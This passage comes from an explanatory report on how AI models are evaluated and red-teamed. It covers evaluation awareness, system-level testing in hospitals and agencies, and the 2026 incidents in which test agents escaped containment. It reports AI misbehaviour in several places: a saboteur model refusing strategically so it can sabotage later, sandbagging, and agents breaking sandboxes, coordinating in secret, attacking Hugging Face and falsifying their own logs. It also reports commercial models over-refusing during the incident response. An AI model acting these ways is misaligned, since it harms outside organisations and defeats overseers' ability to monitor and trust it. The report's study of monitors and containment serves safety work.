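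Other disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 answers from Llama-3 that the reviewer considered harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews.

The choice of cutoff for harm can also lead a test to find no harmful answers. One evaluator scored harm from 1 to 5. For the same model and answers, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%. At those rates, a test of 100 independent answers would have a 1% chance of finding no harmful answers under the first rule and a 27% chance under the second.

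Anthropic also advises against counting refusals alone, since a model that refuses every question about suicide fails people who need support. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company recommends checking automated judges against human experts. These judges can favour longer answers or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning.

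The hospital could ask pharmacists to decide whether each answer might lead to a dangerous dose. They would still need a written rule for doubtful cases and could not judge everything. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can tell whether code would work may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

### When a model recognises the test

Even with good questions and scoring, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability may answer as it would have anyway, behave better than usual, or sandbag (deliberately underperform). The evidence is strongest that models can recognize tests and weakest that they sandbag spontaneously.

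In one experimental training run, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured a rise in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from 2% to 20.6%. Recognition can therefore become more common during training, but a model that recognises more tests does not necessarily behave differently in them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that the ways of measuring this are imperfect. Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning, which may omit a suspicion of being tested that influenced the answer.

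Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In two of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, models connected to the real internet repeatedly described it as a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that claim about one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, partly because making the situation look more real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's written remark that something is a test is therefore poor evidence of why it acted as it did.

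There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being observed. Kumari reports that Anthropic's models altered their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised a test. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of the planted saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how this could defeat an audit. When given an unauthorised order to release another model, it wrote that if the situation was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused. Its visible conduct showed nothing wrong, and the auditors could detect its motive only because they read its reasoning.

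Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, has mostly appeared where researchers arranged it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and they cite earlier experiments in which models adjusted their scores to match weaker systems. These results show that sandbagging is possible and can be hard to detect, but not that a commercial model has hidden a dangerous ability on its own initiative during a real pre-release test.

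How much a clean result lowers the probability that an assistant is unsafe depends on whether the assistant recognises test questions individually or recognises the whole test. Suppose an unsafe assistant would give harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 but gives none when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random fifth of the questions, its chance of passing 520 of them rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, which hardly matters. But the questions may share a format that identifies them all as a test. If there is an even chance that the assistant recognises this format and then behaves well throughout, it has at least a 50% chance of passing, however many questions the test has. If the probability that the assistant is unsafe was 50% before the test, a clean result can then lower it to no less than 33%.

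Kaur points out that this also undermines positive controls. Testers who measure their detection rate on a planted model that does not recognise the test will overestimate their chance of catching one that does.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model is unable to undermine its own assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the company's case and disagreed mainly about how sensitive that assessment was. It thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and it noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

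Whether a system recognises a test probably matters less for honest mistakes. An assistant that has learned the wrong dose for a drug cannot give the right one just because it recognises a test, although it might check its work more carefully.

### What realistic tests and internal evidence add

Developers can build tests from records of real work, which makes the questions more realistic and the tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has started to do this, and its auditors also connect the scenarios to realistic computer systems. But a test's realism cannot prove that the model mistook it for real use.

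To find out why a model behaved as it did, researchers can change one detail of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes, which gives much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation. Anthropic replayed the record of an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website. The model engaged with the site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding evidence that the company was a genuine, long-established business left the figure at about 67%, but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Apparent permission evidently mattered more to the model's behaviour than whether the target was real.

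Simulations leave more doubt about how a model would behave in use. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

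Examining a model's internal activity has so far helped only modestly, although a model's internal state may be harder to disguise than its answers. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models but helped little on harder ones. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced success across all models from 35.5% to 22.3%. Taylor and colleagues' detectors correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms about honest ones. Such tools can suggest where to look, but the absence of an alarm is not yet a good reason to trust a test that found no problems.

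Brief extra training is a more promising way to uncover hidden abilities. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test task, all of them regained their full performance. Training on other kinds of task did not work. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the method could not reliably identify sandbagging. But a developer measuring how dangerous a model could be can train it first and use the higher score, without knowing why the original score was low. The researchers caution that if a model hid its abilities for its own reasons, they might be harder to restore than those of the models they built. They also tested only tasks with clear right answers.

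A hospital usually cannot train its supplier's model or inspect its internal activity, but it can have pharmacists check a random sample of the assistant's answers to real questions, ideally before anyone acts on them. Because the questions come from ordinary use, there is no test for the assistant to recognise. The pharmacists may still miss errors, so the hospital should slip some known mistakes into the sample and count how many they catch.

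## Testing the whole system in hospitals, public agencies and armed forces

When pharmacists check an AI assistant's answers to nurses' real questions, they also test the ward's records and how the nurses phrase things. A developer's test usually leaves these out because it covers a model alone or a product in a standard set-up. That test can be enough for a hospital to reject a model, for example if the model recommends fatal doses in reply to plain questions. But it is seldom enough to justify adopting a model where errors could do serious harm, because the same model can do well in one organisation and badly in another.

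### How one model can produce different outcomes

A system in use includes the model, the customer's instructions, the records the model reads, the tools it can operate, the staff who act on its output, their workload, and the chance that one of them catches an error.

A benefits agency might buy a model to flag fraudulent claims. The developer tested it on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims, and it flagged 450 of the fraudulent ones and 50 of the honest ones, so nine flags in ten were right. But only 100 of the 10,000 claims the agency receives each month are fraudulent. With the same error rates as in the test, the model would flag 90 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones each month, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

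The agency's investigators have time to check 300 of those 1,080 flags, and they find about 25 fraudulent claims. If the agency stops payments as soon as the model flags a claim, 990 honest people lose their income, and at the end of the month investigators have still not checked about 715 of their claims. If it stops payments only after an investigator confirms fraud, honest claimants keep their money, but the agency goes on paying about 75 fraudulent claims. The developer could not have predicted either result from its own test, because both depend on the mix of claims, the number of investigators and the agency's own rule for stopping payments.

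Investigators who see eleven false alarms for every real fraud may also start dismissing flags without reading the file. Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar danger in software that monitors AI systems, where frequent false alarms can lead staff to miss a real alarm.

### Red teaming an organisation

Majumdar and colleagues distinguish red teaming the model from red teaming the whole system, and they think AI developers concentrate too much on the model. In system red teaming, testers look for anything an organisation did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real conditions. This covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

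At the benefits agency, a red team would start before the agency chose a model. It would ask whether catching fraud requires AI at all, and what the system must never do, such as cut off an honest claimant without a hearing. During design, it would look for signs that investigators will rely too heavily on the system's flags. It would then check whether the training data merely records whom investigators suspected in the past, and whether attackers could tamper with the software that connects the model to the payment system.

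Once the system was running, the red team would ask what would happen if an update failed, and whether anyone would notice accuracy declining as claims changed. Retiring the system also has risks, because other offices may have come to depend on its flags and the agency may lose its knowledge of how the system tended to fail.

The people testing the model and the people testing the whole system should share their findings. If the system's testers learn that many claims arrive as poor scans, the model's testers should test the model on poor scans. If the model's testers find that hidden instructions in a document can change a decision, somebody should check who can upload documents.

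Majumdar and colleagues argue from military and security practice, and do not show that organisations that follow their programme have fewer failures. They acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Their programme is also so broad that it resembles good management in general, and a small hospital could afford only part of it. Such a hospital would probably do best to start by asking whether to use AI and what it must never do, since this costs little and can prevent the hospital from buying the wrong system.

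### Changing the rule but keeping the models

Chen calls testing deployment rules "institutional red-teaming" and has experimental evidence that such rules matter. Chen ran the shared-fund game described earlier 33,924 times on seven models. For every model, changing only the rule for who suffered when the fund fell short shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points.

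For example, suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units, and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents could cover this together. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can keep their units and let the poorest agent bear the loss. Under this rule, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model. Chen tried 228 combinations of resources and targets, and the rule was not clearly the safest in any of them for any model.

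In a further experiment on GPT-5.1, Chen deleted the sentence that named who would be eliminated but left the consequences unchanged. In single-round games, elimination of the poorest fell from 81% to 22%, and average contributions rose from 29% to 129% of what the fund needed. Over three rounds, however, the elimination rate fell only from 87% to 65%, because agents often worked out the rule from the first elimination. Testing only single rounds would have made the new wording look much safer than it was.

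Organisations may write similar rules without treating them as safety decisions. For example, an office that runs several agents might take computing power away from whichever one falls behind. Chen's evidence suggests that the office should test this rule with the models it plans to use, and test it again when it replaces them. The office cannot use the experiment to predict how large the effect would be, because the game had no human participants, the agents could not talk to one another, and elimination was the only penalty. The models tested also included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose developers have since released more capable ones.

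### Clinicians as red teamers

For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists. The participants wrote 376 prompts a doctor might use, such as requests to summarise a messy patient note, suggest a treatment or draft a message. They looked for answers that were unsafe, breached privacy, contained false information or showed bias, and six medically trained reviewers then rechecked the answers.

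The reviewers considered 25.8% of GPT-3.5's answers inappropriate, compared with 16.5% for GPT-4 and 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access. The researchers later gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, a newer model, and the figure was 20.4%. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about its current products.

The comparison between versions is still useful because, for 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer but at least one newer version did not. Chance may explain some of these reversals, since the study had only one answer per prompt from each version. Even so, a hospital should not assume that an upgrade preserves everything the old version got right.

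The share of inappropriate answers was also a poor guide to danger. It was lower for treatment plans (16.1%) than for text summaries (22.7%), but almost half of the inappropriate treatment answers could have harmed a patient who followed them, compared with about a fifth of the inappropriate summaries. A hospital that compared only how often answers were inappropriate might have chosen the more dangerous use.

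Many errors were hard to spot. ChatGPT cited real medical papers that were unrelated to its advice. In one case, it missed an abbreviation at the bottom of the note and wrongly reported that a patient was receiving nothing to prevent blood clots. To catch such mistakes, a doctor has to look up the papers or reread the note, which takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. Chang and colleagues did not measure how many of these errors a busy doctor would catch. Their overall figure of 20.1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT goes wrong in a clinic, since the participants were trying to make it fail.

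### Automated attacks on medical models

Programs can now do much of this work. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that alter medical questions to make a model get them wrong. The researchers started with MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and kept only those the model had answered correctly. The attacking agent then had up to five rounds to change the model's answer, by methods such as adding a distracting story, suggesting a wrong diagnosis or inserting a physically impossible measurement.

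For the median model, 94% of the previously correct answers became wrong, and for the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, 69% did. The researchers repeated the exercise on 192 open-ended cases with the six models that had done best on them, and more than 70% of the attacks succeeded.

The benchmark scores clearly overstated how reliable these models were under pressure. But the 94% is not an error rate for patients, because patients do not normally spend five rounds trying to mislead their doctor's software. The attacks that could happen by accident are more worrying. For example, a patient may tell a long story in which only one detail matters, or a tired doctor may type in a wrong suspicion and ask the model to confirm it. A hospital would learn more from the success rates of those attacks than from the overall rate.

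The models included o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and newer ones were already available when the paper appeared in July 2026. Pan and colleagues designed their software to keep generating new attacks, so others could repeat the audit on current models. A repeat audit would still test models rather than hospitals, since nobody in the experiment had a patient's file open or could ask a colleague.

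### The Pentagon's exercise on military medicine

The US Defense Department came closer to testing particular uses. In late 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reports that the participants tried three language models in two roles, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy.

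The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, an average of about four each. Some were related to patients' demographics. Without knowing how many attempts the participants made or how severe each finding was, outsiders cannot tell whether the models were nearly ready or dangerous.

The department also withheld the models' names, saying it had masked them to prevent bias during the evaluation. This was sensible while people were scoring the answers, but withholding the names afterwards meant that a hospital could not tell whether its own supplier's model was among the three, or whether that model had since been replaced.

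The exercise was more useful to the department. Officials planned to turn the findings into benchmarks for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) presents the exercise alongside new planning guidance for AI in military health care. These preparations are reasonable, but an exercise with fictional cases in a quiet room could reveal only that a summary left out an allergy, not whether a medic would notice the omission in a field hospital with casualties arriving.

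### Testing people and the model together

Testers have to include medics or caseworkers in the experiment to find out what they would notice. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises usually end as soon as the model produces something harmful, without establishing what a person would do with it. They recommend comparing people working with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The paper is about how much AI helps people who want to do harm, but the same design suits a hospital or public agency.

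Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency decide 90% of claims correctly on their own, the model decides 80% correctly, and caseworkers using the model decide 85% correctly. The model has made the caseworkers less accurate, perhaps because they accept its advice when their own judgement would have been right. An agency that compared only the last two figures would miss this and conclude that human oversight was working, because the caseworkers had improved on the model. Vaccaro and colleagues measure the effect of adding AI by dividing the combined result by what people achieve alone. Here the ratio is 0.94, and anything below 1 means people did better without the AI.

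The trial should also give caseworkers their normal workload, since people with time to spare may check the model's advice more carefully.

A small, inconclusive trial can be mistaken for a reassuring one. To avoid this, Vaccaro and colleagues advise deciding in advance what range of differences would be too small to matter, then testing whether the true difference falls within that range. This takes more cases, but it gives the agency evidence that the model does no serious harm.

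Trials with people can take months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using cheaper benchmark scores to predict how a new version would affect people's performance, and repeating the full trial when the prediction looks worrying. Making these predictions would require data from past trials, which few organisations have.

### What US agencies have to do before using AI

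The main rules for US federal agencies are in a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists patient diagnosis and treatment among the health-related examples.

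Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the agency has no access to the model, it can send questions to the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the supplier and receive the results. The second option is weaker because the supplier runs the test and sees the questions. The testing requirement does not mention adversaries, so an agency could meet it without red teaming.

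The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk after seeing the reviewer's comments. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. If a use does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must safely stop it.

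Agencies can be excused from these requirements in two main ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where feasible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

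The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Its rules therefore exclude a system that helps choose targets but may cover a chatbot in a military hospital, although an error by either could kill someone. The Defense Department has its own policies for AI in national security systems.

### Whether agencies complied in 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop the uses that lacked them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

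The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, reported that it had complied. It filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. This is some evidence that the deadline changed what the department did, though one can't tell from a completed form how good the tests were. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

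Other agencies decided that uses they had classed as high-impact were not. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, one of which was Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a use removes the duty to apply the safeguards, and the agency that decides whether to reclassify is the one that wants to keep the tool.

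The benefits agency could similarly argue that its investigators make the decisions and the model only flags claims. But under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. If payments stop as soon as the model flags a claim, its output is plainly the basis for stopping them, whatever an investigator does later.

Waivers were rare. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop. They may have done the tests, but the public had no way to check. The uses in question at Homeland Security include an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

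Some agencies have been slow to report even which AI they use. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, after missing the requirement from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its seven projects were still at an early stage, so the delay probably harmed nobody. But such gaps will matter more as agencies adopt more AI. Their use of it more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

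### Where responsibility can fall between developer and user

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. The supplier must manage the risks, test the system, document it and make human oversight possible. The user must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If the system appears dangerous, the user must suspend it and inform the supplier. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

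These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Even with such rules, the parties can each do their own part properly and still leave a gap between them. A third company is often involved, so a hospital may depend on a model developer it has no contract with. Chang and colleagues note, for example, that Epic, which makes patient-record software, announced a partnership with Microsoft in 2023.

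| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | How a failure can escape testing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | The customer assumes that the developer tested its particular use |
| Instructions, records and tools | Software supplier and customer | Each tests its own part, but nobody tests the combination |
| Checking by staff | Customer | The supplier relies on human review that staff have no time to do |
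| Updates | Developer or software supplier | The customer relies on test results for an older version |

US agencies require an official's signature, which helps because it makes one person accountable for the whole system. But that official may know only what the supplier chose to disclose. The signature is a better safeguard if the official can demand a trial with the agency's own staff and refuse to sign without one.

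Under the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for sorting emergency patients takes on the legal duties of a supplier. The original supplier normally has to help by providing information and technical access, but it does not have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have to show that the tool was safe without the information it needed to do so. It should therefore read the supplier's terms before it builds anything, and make sure the contract gives it the right to test the system and to be told about every update.

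## Harm done during testing, before any release

A hospital that wins the right to test a system must make sure the test hurts nobody. If its red team hides instructions in live patient records and the system follows one of them, a patient could get the wrong dose. Working on copies of the records avoids this. Developers also try to isolate their tests for dangerous abilities from the outside world, but in 2026 they failed several times and harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part.

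### Why these tests are risky

To learn how much damage a model could do, testers have to let it try. A refusal shows little about ability, so they often weaken the model's safeguards. They also give it an attacker's goal and tools, such as a computer for running programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tests cyber abilities partly to decide which safeguards a released model will need, and that these tests run with less protection than its products have.

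OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. It can therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release, and the main protection for everyone else is the isolated environment it runs in. Testers have to build that environment before they know how strong it must be, because the test is meant to measure how well the model can get past defences.

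### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents were supposed to work separately, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

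Agents usually started looking for ways to cheat when their task was impossible, which the designers of ExploitGym had not intended. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

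Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it still had a goal to reach. When another hesitated, a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals among the causes. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this tendency.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they could have changed some of the company's private source code. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, but it found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

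Over-refusal by commercial models then hindered the victim's investigation, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open Chinese model on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It reported the break-in to the police and other authorities as the work of an unknown party, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

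| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team begins repairs |
| July 8 | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
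| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then announces it |

OpenAI had therefore seen the essential behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Its alert came eight days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company had the evidence but did not get it to the right people, so more red teaming would not have fixed this.

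The outside investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at one week in July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to the company's models. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their editorial decisions.

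In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of their account of what they did. All of the falsification was small in scale, but testers who rely on an agent's own records to establish that it behaved well still need to check those records.

### Other developers and a government tester

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The breaches went back to April, so the public learned of some of them months late. The testers had set up the exercises incorrectly, which left models that were following an attacker's instructions connected to the real internet. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

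Meta also found that its systems had hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). ITPro reported that a testing company called Irregular supplied the faulty set-ups behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also had an incident during a test by Irregular. A specialist contractor can bring skills that a developer lacks, but when several developers hire the same one, a single mistake can recur in all their tests.

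The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, someone who watches only 20 of them has about an 18% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. A short trial of a test environment is therefore poor evidence that a long series of tests will be safe.

### Why a decision at release comes too late

OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so rules about release would not have helped. A review that begins when a developer plans to release a model would never have examined it. The US government's voluntary reviews, for example, take place up to 30 days before release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, incorrectly states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July.

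Outsiders can be exposed to harm before release, during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI's agents first built a message board and reached the internet in May, during training. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. Internal use adds risk because employees want the model to do real work. IT之家, summarising OpenAI's November account, reports that staff can connect models to more of the internet, internal messages and company code. At that stage OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation, so it depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring by people or programs.

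A developer should therefore have to make a decision before each of these stages. Before a test, for instance, it could record which safeguards are off, which outside systems the model might reach, who is monitoring the test and what would make them stop it. Safety cases for training runs are one way to do this.

Early decisions are harder in one respect, because reviewers have less evidence about a model that is still changing. The "cannot rule out" rule that companies have applied to biological weapons would help. Reviewers would require strong isolation unless they had good evidence that a model could not escape, and would reassess it as training continued.

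### Pauses and tighter isolation

After the attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. In it, the company acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

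Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's new monitoring rules. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The tighter security around the test environments also caused significant costs and delays.

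These rules would probably have been fast enough in July. Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring in place, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour, so the replay was a favourable test.

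The September incident, in which a model got around OpenAI's network restrictions, is better evidence because nobody had rehearsed it. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, that had taken eight days from the start of the attack. Still, the model found a way out even though OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed its research environments in August.

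The 11-day pause that followed was OpenAI's second in three months. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded in its November account that nobody should rely on a sandbox alone. Its research environments now have several layers of isolation, so that one mistake should not let a model out.

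OpenAI also built its emergency stop to fail safely. Raj reported that if Control Room stops working, the research models it covers cannot produce any more output. An attack that disabled Control Room would therefore halt the research rather than free the agents.

### Red teaming the test environment

In October OpenAI described using its strongest models to attack the environments meant to contain such models. The red team's aim was to find gaps in the containment before a model in training did. OpenAI's findings include ways out of supposedly secure virtual computers, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. These are much the same kinds of failure as in July, even though the company had by then spent weeks strengthening its defences.

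AI models are suited to testing whether an environment is secure because they resemble the systems it has to contain. But if they fail to escape, that shows only that current models did not get out with the time and computing power they had, so the developer has to repeat the test before training or testing a more capable model.

Developers also need to contain the attacking models. Letting their best model look for routes to the internet is another dangerous test, so they should run it behind a second barrier, with people ready to stop it.

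People can check parts of the environment without running a model, for instance by confirming that a test computer has no working connection to the outside. They can also make sure that a warning from one team reaches the others. When the containment failed in May, somebody noticed, so planting a false warning and tracking it through the company might have been as useful as another attack.

### California's lawsuit

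California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The lawsuit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a considerable number of people.

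The 80-odd incidents that Bonta cites are losses of control during testing that OpenAI reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* quotes the state as calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

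OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not rebut the charge that OpenAI could have prevented its own. The company had warnings in May, and NPR reports that it admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This does not settle whether OpenAI broke California law, and a public nuisance claim over software testing may be hard to prove.

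The fines would be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is asking for a court order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. That order could matter much more than the fines, because it would let someone outside the company enforce precautions that OpenAI now adopts by choice.

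### Whether to license or restrict such tests

The incidents are an argument for licensing dangerous tests or allowing fewer of them. Hugging Face got no benefit from the test that damaged it and had no chance to object. Bonta compares AI with cars and toys, and says companies should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A licence could require isolation, live monitoring and prompt reports of any escape, and an authority could withdraw it from a developer that ignored warnings.

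OpenAI instead calls the attack a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. One of the three outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also thought it was a major warning, and perhaps the last. If developers stopped testing for dangerous abilities, they might release such models without knowing what they could do, which would put many more people at risk.

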